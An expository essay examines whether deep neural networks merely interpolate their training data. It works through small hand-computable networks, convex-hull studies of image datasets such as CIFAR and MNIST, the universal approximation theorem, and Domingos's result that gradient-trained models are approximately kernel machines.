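# Do deep neural networks only interpolate their training data? What architecture adds to the data

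## What does it mean to say that a neural network only interpolates?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs paired with labels or passages of text paired with the next word, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs come close to the correct ones. Current systems for recognizing images, predicting protein structures and producing text use deep neural networks, which apply many layers of simple operations one after another.

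Deep neural networks are often said to only interpolate. In the older sense of the word, to interpolate is to draw a curve through measured points and read off the values in between; to extrapolate is to continue the curve past the last point. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes a "prevailing folk-theory" that networks are good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation. If networks could only interpolate, they would be competent only within the range of their training data, and the only way to widen that range would be to gather more data. The alternative is that the architecture, meaning the fixed form of the network as opposed to its adjustable numbers, also helps determine the output for inputs unlike any training example. Nobody has a complete answer yet, and in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) notes that computer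 scientists still struggle to understand why some models do so well on new data.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function (the activation function) to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns max(0, z) for a total z, so positive totals stay the same and negative ones become zero. A layer is a group of units that take the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines the architecture as the activation function together with the number and sizes of the layers. Training sets the weights and biases.

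Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, use a network with two ReLU units that anyone can check on paper:

N(u, v) = max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

The first unit has weights 1 and −1, the second has −1 and 1, and the output layer adds the two results. For the inputs (1, 0) the units return 1 and 0, so the output is 1. For (0, 1) they return 0 and 1, and the output is again 1. For (0, 0) and (1, 1) both units return 0, so the output is 0. The network therefore computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. A weighted sum without the activation function cannot do this. If au + bv + c equals 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), then c is 0, a and b are 1, and the value at (1, 1) is 2 instead of the required 0.

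Depth is the number of layers applied one after another. Here it is two, counting the hidden layer and the output layer, though Petersen and Zech count only hidden layers and would call it one. Courtois and colleagues use N repeatedly in a deeper network to find whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. The network applies N to neighbouring pairs, then to neighbouring pairs of the results, and so on until one bit is left. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0 and then 1, which is correct, since the string has three 1s. A string of 128 bits takes seven rounds. Every pair within a round goes through the same weights, which is called weight sharing.

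Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). If all the weights and biases inside F are zero and the input is 7, the block returns 7 with the connection and 0 without it. A block with a residual connection therefore leaves its input unchanged by default, and F has to represent only the change.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Suppose the output layer of the small network multiplies its two units by a and c before adding them, and training starts at a = 0.5 and c = 1. The network then returns 0.5 instead of 1 for (1, 0) and gets the other three cases right. With squared error averaged over the four cases, the loss is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. Gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope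 with respect to a is 2 × (0.5 − 1)/4 = −0.25, so a step size of 0.4 raises a by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, to 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.04. Further steps bring a towards 1. The slope with respect to c is zero, so c doesn't change.

Engineers want a network to do well on examples it was not trained on, so they hold back some data and measure the error there. A network that does much worse on this test data than on its training data has overfitted. The mathematical framework that Petersen and Zech present assumes that training examples and new cases come from the same probability distribution. In that framework, a good test score is evidence of how the network will do on more cases of the same kind, but only weak evidence of how it will do on other kinds of input. The argument over interpolation is mostly about those other inputs.

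### Why data alone never fix the answer

Take a yes/no function of three bits u, v and w. There are eight possible inputs. Suppose the training data show six of them, all except the two in which u and v are both 1. The correct output is 0 in the two cases where u and v are both 0, and 1 in the four cases where exactly one of them is 1. Four functions fit these examples perfectly:

| Output at (1, 1, 0) | Output at (1, 1, 1) | Rule in words |
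|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | exactly one of u and v is 1 |
| 1 | 1 | at least one of u and v is 1 |
| 1 | 0 | at least one of u and v is 1, but not all three bits |
| 0 | 1 | exactly one of u and v is 1, or all three bits are |

For each missing case, two of the rules give 0 and two give 1, so the examples don't favor either answer. More data would reduce the problem but not remove it. With m cases missing there are 2^m possible completions, and a function of 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10^30 cases, more than any training set could hold. To give any answer, a learner must therefore prefer some completions to others for reasons that lie outside the examples. This preference is called its inductive bias, which is unrelated to the constant inside a unit. A natural one is a preference for rules with short descriptions. A learner with this bias would discard the two longer rules in the table but would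 still have to choose between "exactly one" and "at least one".

Two tiny networks show where such a preference can come from. Both ignore w, and both reach zero loss on the six examples by adjusting only a and c. The first is a·max(0, u − v) + c·max(0, v − u). Training brings both weights to 1. In the missing cases, where u and v are both 1, each unit returns 0, so the network's form fixes the output at 0 whatever a and c are, which matches "exactly one". The second network is a·max(0, u + v) + c·max(0, u + v − 1). Training again brings a to 1, but the second unit returns 0 on all six examples, so gradient descent never changes c. The output on the missing cases is 2 + c, which depends on where c started. If c started at −1, the network computes "at least one"; if it started at −2, "exactly one"; if it started at 0, the output is 2, which is neither yes nor no.

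### What universal approximation guarantees

People who doubt that networks are limited often appeal to the universal approximation theorem. In the version with one hidden layer of h units, the network computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_h σ(w_h·x + b_h)

where σ is a continuous activation function. Suppose σ is not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and every tolerance ε > 0, there is some number of units h and some choice of weights for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of K. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, traces the result through several stages. George Cybenko and Ken-ichi Funahashi independently proved it for S-shaped activation functions, Kurt Hornik extended it to any that are bounded, continuous and non-constant, and Moshe Leshno showed that being non-polynomial is exactly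 the condition required. It is easy to see why polynomials fail. With σ(z) = z², the sum is a quadratic however many units it has. ReLU qualifies. The number of units has to be free to grow as the tolerance shrinks, a condition that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes explicit.

In a ReLU network with one input, each unit adds a bend to a line, so enough units can follow any continuous curve with short straight pieces. Ten units, with bends at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, match x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025.

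The theorem gives no guarantee outside the region. After its last bend, the ten-unit network continues as a straight line with slope 1.9, so at x = 10 it returns 18.1, while x² is 100. Adding one more unit, 9.1·max(0, x − 1), raises the output at 10 to exactly 100 without changing it anywhere between 0 and 1. A different multiplier could make the output at 10 any other number, and all these networks would satisfy the theorem equally well.

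*The Extrapolation Problem*, a forum post, argued that today's networks cannot extrapolate at all. One commenter objected that networks are universal approximators, so they can approximate an extrapolating function too. Another replied that a result which holds for all functions cannot show that networks extrapolate, because extrapolating means guessing one function in particular. The second commenter is right about the theorem. The first still has a fair point about capacity, since some setting of the weights does extrapolate correctly, but that setting is hard to find from the training examples.

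Berzal lists three other things the approximation theorems do not establish: how many units a given accuracy needs, whether gradient descent will find the right weights, and whether the result will work on new data. A theorem by Andrew Barron partly answers the first question. For functions without too much fine detail, in a precise sense, the error with h units need be no larger than C/√h, so quadrupling the units halves the bound. The gap is wider for training, because a network may be able to represent a function and still not learn it. Courtois and colleagues built the odd-or-even architecture described above for strings of 128 bits, and knew that a width of 2 was enough because they had worked out the correct weights. Despite heavy tuning, training on 10,000 examples never found a correct solution at any width below 8 unless the weights started very near the known answer. From width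 8 upwards, training succeeded without such a starting point.

### Four meanings of one word

A simple example shows how the meanings of "interpolate" differ. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the outputs are 2, 4 and 6, and the model is a straight line through zero, y = ax. This is a network with one weight and no activation function. Gradient descent moves a from 0 to 2. Now suppose the true rule is to double the input, and we give the trained model the input 100.

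**Exact fitting.** For statisticians, a model interpolates when it reproduces every training output exactly. Cosma Shalizi uses the word this way in the online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), and Petersen and Zech devote a chapter to interpolation in this sense. The line y = 2x passes through all three points, so it interpolates. If the outputs change slightly, to 2.1, 3.8 and 6.1, the best-fitting line is still y = 2x, but it misses every point and so no longer interpolates, even though its predictions are the same. Not fitting the data exactly can be an advantage when the data are noisy. Shalizi calculates that if the noise has variance σ², a model that matches the noisy outputs exactly has an expected squared error of 2σ² on fresh outputs at the same inputs, compared with σ² for the true function.

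**Hull interpolation.** Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation by where a new input lies. A prediction is interpolation if the input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs, with non-negative weights that sum to one. They warn readers not to confuse this with zero training loss. In the example, the hull runs from 1 to 3, so 2.5 lies inside it and 100 lies far outside. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise calls prediction between two training inputs interpolation and prediction beyond them extrapolation. Laura Ruis's blog post on the LeCun paper gives a two-dimensional example, a square with corners (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The point (1.5, 1.5) is the plain average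 of the corners, so it lies in the hull, while (2.5, 2) does not.

An input can be outside the hull without containing large numbers. In the three-bit problem, training included cases with u = 1 and cases with v = 1, but the missing inputs are still outside the hull because no corner of a cube is a weighted average of the other corners. "Extrapolation" therefore needs a qualifier. Going from inputs up to 3 to an input of 100 is extrapolation in range, handling u = 1 and v = 1 together for the first time is extrapolation in combination, and handling longer strings than any in training is extrapolation in length. Balestriero and colleagues argue that new inputs almost never fall inside the hull for real images and other data with many dimensions.

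**Example-weighted prediction.** A model can also interpolate in the sense that its output is a sum over training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. The function that measures the similarity is a kernel. This holds for the straight line. Starting from a = 0, each step of gradient descent adds to a some multiple of each training input, and the final prediction works out as

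y(x) = (1·x/14)·2 + (2·x/14)·4 + (3·x/14)·6 = 2x

The prediction is a weighted sum of all the training outputs, where each weight is proportional to the product of the corresponding training input and the new input. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) generalizes this to deep networks, with a more complicated kernel in place of the product. Domingos writes that such a model "memorizes" its data but does not call this interpolation. Courtois and colleagues concluded from the theorem that trained networks "can be seen as mere interpolators". But the formula can still give correct predictions far from the data. At x = 100, the three weights are about 7, 14 and 21, and the weighted sum is 200, the correct answer. The weights can get this large because the "similarity" between two inputs is their product here, which grows with the size of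 the new input.

**Near-data success.** In everyday arguments, saying that a network only interpolates usually means that it is right only on cases that resemble its training examples. François Chollet, who wrote a widely read deep learning textbook, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both hold views of this kind. According to the summary of Chollet's chapter *Fundamentals of machine learning* (Manning), networks generalize by interpolating between training samples, so they "can only make sense of inputs that are very close" to those samples. Marcus trained a network to copy even numbers and, as Freeborn recounts, got nonsense for odd ones. Resembling the examples is different from lying in their hull, as Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) points out in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. If a training input of 1,000 is added to the other three, 500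 falls inside the hull but is 497 away from the nearest example.

The answer for near-data success also depends on the true outputs, whereas the other three answers can be determined from the model and the inputs alone. If the true outputs stay at 6 for every input above 3, the same line is wrong at 100. A cruder method that copies the output of the nearest training example correctly returns 6.

| Model, given the input 100 | Exact fitting? | Input in the hull? | Example-weighted? | Right only near the data? |
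|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line; outputs 2, 4, 6; truth is 2x | yes | no | yes | no |
| Line; outputs 2.1, 3.8, 6.1; truth is 2x plus noise | no | no | yes | no |
| Line; outputs 2, 4, 6; truth stays at 6 above 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Nearest example; outputs 2, 4, 6; truth is 2x | yes | no | yes | yes |

Writers often establish one of these and conclude another. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020) starts from the observation that deep networks fit each training point exactly and concludes that there is "clearly no hope for extrapolation". The conclusion does not follow, because the line y = 2x also fits each point exactly and is still right at 100. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that a network flexible enough to follow a parabola could just as well follow a curve that suddenly turned into a sine wave. The training points indeed cannot rule out the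 sine wave, just as six cases cannot settle the other two. But a trained network still returns a particular value past the last point, and its inductive bias determines which.

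## Do new inputs lie between the training examples?

If a network succeeds by interpolating between its training inputs, the new inputs it handles well should lie between them. If "between" means inside the convex hull of the training inputs, we can check this without training a network. Almost no new images lie inside the convex hull of the training images. Most of the later dispute is about whether that matters.

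### Testing a single input

To test whether a new input x lies in the hull of the training inputs x₁, …, x_N, a program looks for non-negative weights λ₁, …, λ_N that sum to 1 and satisfy

λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N = x

This is a linear programming problem, which fast solvers can handle. The solver either finds weights that work or proves that there are none. In the square from Ruis's post, weights of 0.14, 0.06, 0.24 and 0.56 on the corners (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2) produce the point (1.3, 1.8), so that point lies inside the square. No weights produce (2.5, 2), because no corner has a first coordinate above 2 and an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

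A point is outside the hull exactly when some flat boundary separates it from all the training inputs. For (2.5, 2), the vertical line at 2.25 is such a boundary. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) tests images by looking for such a boundary. For an image x outside the hull, it then finds the closest point of the hull by choosing the weights that minimize the squared distance between x and the weighted average of the training inputs. For (2.5, 2), the closest point is the corner (2, 2), at a distance of 0.5.

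### How many examples would it take?

When each input is a single number, nearly every new input falls between the smallest and largest training inputs. If the N training inputs and the new one are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the new one falls outside that range with probability 2/(N + 1), because it must be the smallest or largest of the N + 1 values. For 50,000 training inputs, that is about 1 in 25,000.

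The number of training inputs needed to give a new input an even chance of landing inside rises quickly with dimension. Balestriero and colleagues simulated inputs with d independent coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution. By Ruis's reading of their plot, an even chance takes about 10 training inputs when d is 2 and about 250 when d is 7. Volumes give some intuition for this. Suppose there is a training input at every corner of a square with sides of length 1. That square fills a ninth of a square with sides of length 3, and the equivalent cube fills a twenty-seventh of the larger cube. In 20 dimensions the fraction is about 1 in 3.5 billion, even though the small cube has over a million training inputs at its corners.

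For the general case, Balestriero and colleagues quote a 1988 theorem of Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. In their version, the training inputs and the new one are spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that the new input is inside the hull tends to 1 if the number of training inputs, N, is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. This threshold is 1,024/20, or about 51 inputs, for d = 20, and about 10^13 for d = 100. The theorem describes only the limit of very large d, so it guarantees nothing for any particular d. At d = 7, for example, the formula gives 1.6 inputs, which is too few to enclose a new input.

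Bárány and Füredi's threshold is also for a different case. It is roughly the number of points in a ball at which the few that land unusually near the centre start to be surrounded by the others. A typical new point lies close to the surface of the ball, and surrounding it takes far more points. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives thresholds for typical points of e^(d/2) inputs for normally distributed data and d^((d+1)/2) for a ball. At d = 20 these come to about 22,000 and 46 trillion. They are asymptotic too, and e^(d/2) is clearly too low for small d (33 at d = 7, against about 250 in the simulation). But using thresholds for typical points strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' argument that no realistic dataset is big enough. At d = 100, normally distributed data would need about 5 × 10^21 examples.

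### Curved surfaces and flat spaces

Real images occupy only part of the space of possible pixel values. A handwritten digit is still a digit if the stroke tilts or thickens a little, so researchers often picture the digits as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. It might seem easier for training examples to enclose new inputs when the data has this structure.

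Balestriero and colleagues placed data on a single curved line winding through d dimensions and found that the number of training examples needed for new inputs to lie between them still grew exponentially with d. When they confined the data to a flat four-dimensional space instead, adding more dimensions around it made no difference. The number needed therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data.

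A circle is the simplest case. It is a one-dimensional curve, but the smallest flat space that holds it is a two-dimensional plane. If there is a training input at every whole degree, 360 in all, their hull is a polygon. A new input at 0.5° is outside the hull because the polygon's side between 0° and 1° cuts inside the arc. The gap is only 0.00004 of the radius, but however many training inputs there are on the circle, every new point on it that doesn't coincide with one of them is outside the hull.

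An input can also lie outside the flat space. Toby Ord calls this hyperpolation in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), and uses "extrapolation" only for inputs outside the hull but still in the flat space. Suppose all the training photographs are grey but stored in a colour format. Each pixel then has equal red, green and blue values, as does each pixel in any weighted average of the photographs. A colour photograph is therefore outside the hull, however many grey ones are in the training set.

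### What happens with real images

Balestriero and colleagues then tested images from three standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each), CIFAR (small colour photographs, 3,072 numbers each) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 150,528 numbers each). They reduced each image to either a patch from its centre or a blurred and shrunken copy, and increased the size in steps up to 147 numbers. In all three collections, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially and became negligible long before full size. An image whose central patch is outside the hull must itself be outside, because any weights that reproduced the whole image from the training images would also reproduce its patch from theirs.

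An obvious objection is that a network's final decision isn't based on raw pixels. Its earlier layers turn the image into a list of other numbers, called an embedding, and new images might fall between the old ones there. So Balestriero and colleagues repeated the test on the embeddings of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with residual connections. Each embedding has 512 numbers, of which they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random. For comparison they used the same network before any training, and also plain random weighted sums of the pixels. The share of CIFAR test images inside the hull of the 50,000 training images was:

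| Description of the image | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weighted sums of pixels | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ResNet18 before training | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| ResNet18 trained on ImageNet | 92% | 21% | 0% |

The formula 2^(d/2)/d gives a threshold of only about 1,100 examples at d = 30, so it would have predicted the opposite of the result in the last column. The thresholds for normally distributed data fit much better. They are about 150 examples at d = 10, 22,000 at d = 20 and 3.3 million at d = 30.

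Surprisingly, training the network on over a million photographs barely changed how many CIFAR images fell inside the hull. Training may have raised the share on MNIST, from 21% to 52% with 20 numbers per image, but the margins of error are wide. At least for CIFAR, then, training makes images easier to classify by some means other than moving new images into the hull.

This is awkward for engineers who use the hull as a safety check and trust a model's predictions only inside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the practice for neural networks back to Courrieu in 1994 and discusses enlarging the hull, because the plain version may be too strict in high dimensions. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that, for models of atoms and molecules, the check also labels most points in high dimensions as out-of-distribution,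 so it no longer picks out the risky ones.

### How far outside, and does the distance matter?

The new point on the circle was only slightly outside. If the same were true of images, the result would be a technicality. Yousefzadeh measured the distances for CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, and found every test image outside, both in pixels and in the 64 numbers that a trained residual network computes just before its output layer. The largest distance between two training images is 13,621 in pixel units, and the average is 4,838. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) later reported that the test images lie outside by 1% to 27% of that largest distance, with an average of 10%.

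The test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but only moderately far from it. When Yousefzadeh randomly shuffled the pixels of the training and test images, the distances to the hull grew by orders of magnitude, so real test images are much closer to the hull than unrelated data would be.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick also replaced each test image with the closest point of the hull. A network that classified more than 90% of the original images correctly got only 33% of the replacements right. They take this as evidence that the part of an image outside the hull carries information about the object in it. That seems right, but the replacements blend several training images and look ambiguous to people too, so some of the drop may come from the blending. The experiment also counts against the hull as a measure of difficulty, because the network did well on images outside the hull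 and badly on images exactly on it.

Yousefzadeh concludes that accuracy on test images depends on how a classifier's decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where its answer changes from one class to another, extend outside the hull. The training examples determine the boundaries inside the hull, but the test images lie outside it. To illustrate this, Yousefzadeh trained small ReLU networks on two classes of points in a plane. Thirty units were just enough to separate the classes perfectly. Three different training procedures all achieved this separation but produced different boundaries outside the hull.

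From this and a similar example with polynomials, Yousefzadeh argues that networks need more weights than it takes to fit the data, because the spare weights let a network's output change outside the region the training examples span while staying the same inside it. As Yousefzadeh acknowledges, the spare weights allow bad extensions as well as good ones, so the training procedure has to produce a good one.

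Yousefzadeh and Mollick suggest that deep networks have an advantage over simple models on tasks that require going well outside the hull. They contrast photographs with a credit-scoring dataset from the company FICO, on which simple models do as well as deep ones. Nearly half of the FICO test cases are inside the hull, and the rest are outside by only 1.5% on average. But this pattern rests on two datasets, and photographs differ from credit records in many other ways.

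### Inside in one set of coordinates, outside in another

Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the geometry but thinks that Balestriero and colleagues applied the test in the wrong space. Bonnasse-Gahot took small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer, and trained an autoencoder on the outputs of that layer. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers, here 2, 4, 8 or 16, and is trained to rebuild the input from them. When the rebuilt outputs were fed back into the original network, eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy.

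Bonnasse-Gahot then ran the hull test on those few numbers instead of the 128. With 2, 4 or 8 of them, almost all test images were inside the hull. With 16, about half were.

Both results can be right because they describe the inputs differently. On the circle, the new input at 0.5° is outside the hull of its neighbours in the plane, but its angle lies between their angles, 0° and 1°. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder recovers something like the angle, whereas Balestriero and colleagues tested the coordinates the network works in. Freeborn also thinks both accounts are probably right.

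The percentages hardly conflict either. Nearly all test images are inside the hull with 8 numbers in one study, and 92% are with 10 in the other; about half are inside with 16 numbers, and 21% with 20. Both sets of results seem to show the same decline as the dimension increases. I would therefore put little weight on the high percentages in Bonnasse-Gahot's test. Random weighted sums of CIFAR pixels, which involve no learning, put 89% of test images inside at 10 numbers. The finding that so few numbers preserve the accuracy is more informative. Yousefzadeh and Mollick had written that there was no evidence for a feature space in which test images fall inside the hull, and Bonnasse-Gahot's code is a reasonable candidate for one. However, a layer that only has to separate ten classes may not need many dimensions, so the result may not carry over to networks with richer outputs.

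Bonnasse-Gahot's other result, which is harder to dismiss, is that distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly better than hull membership did. The comparison used 16 numbers per image, which left some test images inside the hull and others outside. Images near a training example were usually classified correctly even when they were outside the hull, and images far from any example were more likely to be misclassified even when they were inside it. This pattern held across datasets and network types, except that some distance measures failed to show it for the weakest networks on CIFAR-10. The result supports the claim that networks succeed near their training data, and it doesn't depend on the hull.

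### Can anyone measure interpolation along the surface?

Chollet's version of the claim is about interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie. In *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet distinguishes this from linear interpolation in the surrounding space, and points out that the pixel-by-pixel average of two handwritten digits is usually not a digit. On this view, a network can follow a path along the surface from one digit to another, with every image on the way still looking like a digit. It can do this only where the training examples cover the surface densely, and Chollet warns readers never to expect more than "crude interpolation".

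The hull results don't apply to this claim. On the circle, Chollet would call the input at 0.5° interpolation, and that is surely the more natural description. But the claim is hard to turn into a measurement, because someone would have to find the surface, choose coordinates on it, and decide how densely the examples must cover it. Without a standard for density, a defender can explain any success by saying the examples were close enough and any failure by saying they weren't.

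The choice of coordinates matters even when the surface is known exactly. If the training angles are the whole degrees from 0° to 359°, a new input at 359.5° is outside their range, although it is as close to its neighbours as an input at 0.5°. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives an example of the opposite effect. A new number x far beyond the training range requires extrapolation in range, but if the network receives sin x and cos x instead of x, old and new inputs all lie on the same circle. This makes prediction easy if the true function repeats itself and misleading if it doesn't, and we may not be able to tell which from the training examples alone.

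Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The data manifold under the microscope*, observe that researchers can estimate the geometry of real-world data only coarsely. They therefore built test datasets by adding more transformations to two simple image sets, dSprites and COIL-20. Researchers could eventually use datasets like these to test Chollet's claim properly, at least for simple images.

The closest thing to a direct measurement so far uses similarity rather than position. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares inputs by how the network's output for each would respond to small changes in the weights. Accuracy was higher when the training and test data were more similar by this measure, which agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot's finding for distance. In another experiment, a network trained without the digits 5 to 9 formed clear clusters for the digits in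 its training data but not for the missing ones.

The paper treats the missing clusters as a sign of failed extrapolation. I find that less convincing, because nothing in the training rewarded the network for telling a 5 from an 8. The clusters also come from a flattened picture of a high-dimensional space, and such pictures can mislead. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight flattening methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but many appeared to lie inside it in the flattened pictures.

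### A lookup table extrapolates too

The hull test depends only on the inputs, so every CIFAR test image counts as extrapolation whatever model labels it. This is true of a deep network, a lookup table that gives each new image the label of its closest training image, and a program that guesses at random.

Some very simple methods can also classify images outside the hull correctly. Yousefzadeh cites earlier work with Furong Huang on MNIST, in which each image was reduced to 100 numbers describing its patterns at different scales. Measuring the distance from a test digit to the hull of each class predicted the right label more than 98.5% of the time, without a neural network. The hull test does refute the idea that image networks succeed because new images are weighted averages of old ones. But a lookup table passes the same test, so the result is not evidence that depth, residual connections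 or any other part of the architecture helps.

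## Is a trained network just a weighted sum of its training examples?

Example-weighted prediction is a property of the model itself, unlike hull interpolation. Domingos proved in 2020 that the output of nearly any model trained by gradient descent can be written as a sum over its training examples, weighted by similarity. The proof is short and correct, but it supports much less than people often conclude from it.

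The formula resembles a kernel machine, an older kind of model that predicts

y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_N K(x, x_N) + b

Here x₁ to x_N are the training inputs, K is the kernel, and training sets the numbers a₁ to a_N and b. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) require that a₁ to a_N and b not depend on the new input x, and that K be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which means it acts like a dot product between two lists of features. An engineer usually picks K in advance. A common choice when inputs are single numbers is the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), which is 1 for identical inputs and almost 0 for distant ones.

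### From gradient descent to a kernel

Let f(x) be the network's output for a new input x, and let rᵢ be the error on training example i, meaning the correct output minus the network's output. Take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss L. (For other losses, rᵢ becomes the slope of the loss with respect to the output, with its sign reversed.)

If the steps of gradient descent are very small, training becomes a smooth movement, called gradient flow, in which each weight wⱼ changes at the rate −∂L/∂wⱼ. A weight affects the loss only through the outputs on the training examples, so the chain rule gives

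dwⱼ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

The output for the new input changes because the weights change. Applying the chain rule again gives

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · dwⱼ/dt

Substituting the first equation into the second and collecting the terms for each example gives

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ · Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, x′) = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · ∂f(x′)/∂wⱼ

Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. It is large when the same small changes to the weights would move the outputs for both inputs strongly in the same direction. Adding up the changes over the whole of training, from time 0 to time T, gives the trained network:

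f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ rᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of the tangent kernel over training, and multiplies and divides each term by it. The coefficient aᵢ becomes the average error on example i during training, weighted by how similar x and xᵢ were at each moment, and the constant b becomes f₀(x), the output of the untrained network.

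Domingos concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples". He also concludes that deep learning probably doesn't discover new representations of the data, because gradient descent only selects among features that already exist, namely the gradients of a predefined function.

### A weighted sum that extrapolates perfectly

The formula is easy to check on a line through zero, y = wx, this time with two training examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and w starting at 0. The derivative of the output with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel is x·x′ throughout training. The errors are 2 − w and 4 − 2w, which gives

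dw/dt = 1·(2 − w) + 2·(4 − 2w) = 10 − 5w

The solution is w = 2 − 2e^(−5t). The two errors therefore shrink as 2e^(−5t) and 4e^(−5t), and over the whole of training they add up to 0.4 and 0.8. These totals are the weights of the two examples:

y(x) = 0.4·(1·x) + 0.8·(2·x) = 2x

At x = 100 the examples contribute 40 and 160, and the prediction is exactly 200, as it was for the line with three examples. (In Domingos's version, each coefficient is the total divided by the training time and the path kernel is x·x′ multiplied by it, so the products are the same.)

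Domingos suggests that the theorem helps explain why deep networks get worse quickly as inputs move away from the nearest training example, since kernel methods do this in high-dimensional spaces. Kernel methods behave this way when the kernel fades with distance. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, neither training example would contribute noticeably at x = 100. But a path kernel need not fade with distance. Domingos points out that the peaks of a sine wave are all close in gradient space, however far apart they are as inputs.

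Changing the architecture changes the kernel. Suppose the model is y = w|x| instead, which two ReLU units can compute as w·(max(0, x) + max(0, −x)). Both training inputs are positive, so the errors shrink exactly as before, the example weights are again 0.4 and 0.8, and w again ends at 2. But at x = −100, the first model returns −200 and the second returns 200. Since the data and example weights are identical, the difference comes entirely from the kernel, which is x·x′ in the first model and |x|·|x′| in the second. The theorem therefore doesn't show that data explain everything. Domingos agrees that architecture matters in this way, and writes that it builds knowledge of the target function into the kernel.

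The first conclusion, about superposition, is literally true here, since w = 0.4·1 + 0.8·2 = 2. But a single training example (3, 6) would also have given w = 2, so nobody could recover the examples from the trained weight. A network can therefore be a superposition of its examples without storing them as a lookup table does.

The starting network also contributes to the prediction. If w starts at 1 instead of 0, the errors add up to only 0.2 and 0.4, and the examples contribute 0.2x + 0.8x = x. The untrained model supplies the other x, which is half of the prediction of 200.

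### Coefficients that depend on the new input

The model y = wx is a true kernel machine when it starts at 0, because its tangent kernel never changes and its coefficients are the same for every x. Most networks have neither property. A small example is

y = w₁²p + w₂²q

This is a two-layer network without activation functions, in which each input, p and q, passes through its own weight twice. Its tangent kernel is 4w₁²pp′ + 4w₂²qq′. Suppose the network is trained on one example, with p = 2, q = 1 and output 2, and both weights start at 0.01. At first the kernel weights the two inputs equally. But w₁ grows faster because p is larger in the example, and its growth speeds up as it gets larger. Training ends with w₁² at about 0.995 and w₂² at about 0.01, so the kernel now weights p about 100 times as heavily as q.

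The coefficient of the training example also depends on the new input. For the input (1, 0), it is an average of the error weighted by w₁², and for (0, 1) the weight is w₂². After long training, the second coefficient is about twice the first. Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof that the coefficients and b depend on x, unlike in typical kernel machines. The result is not a kernel machine by Bell and colleagues' definition.

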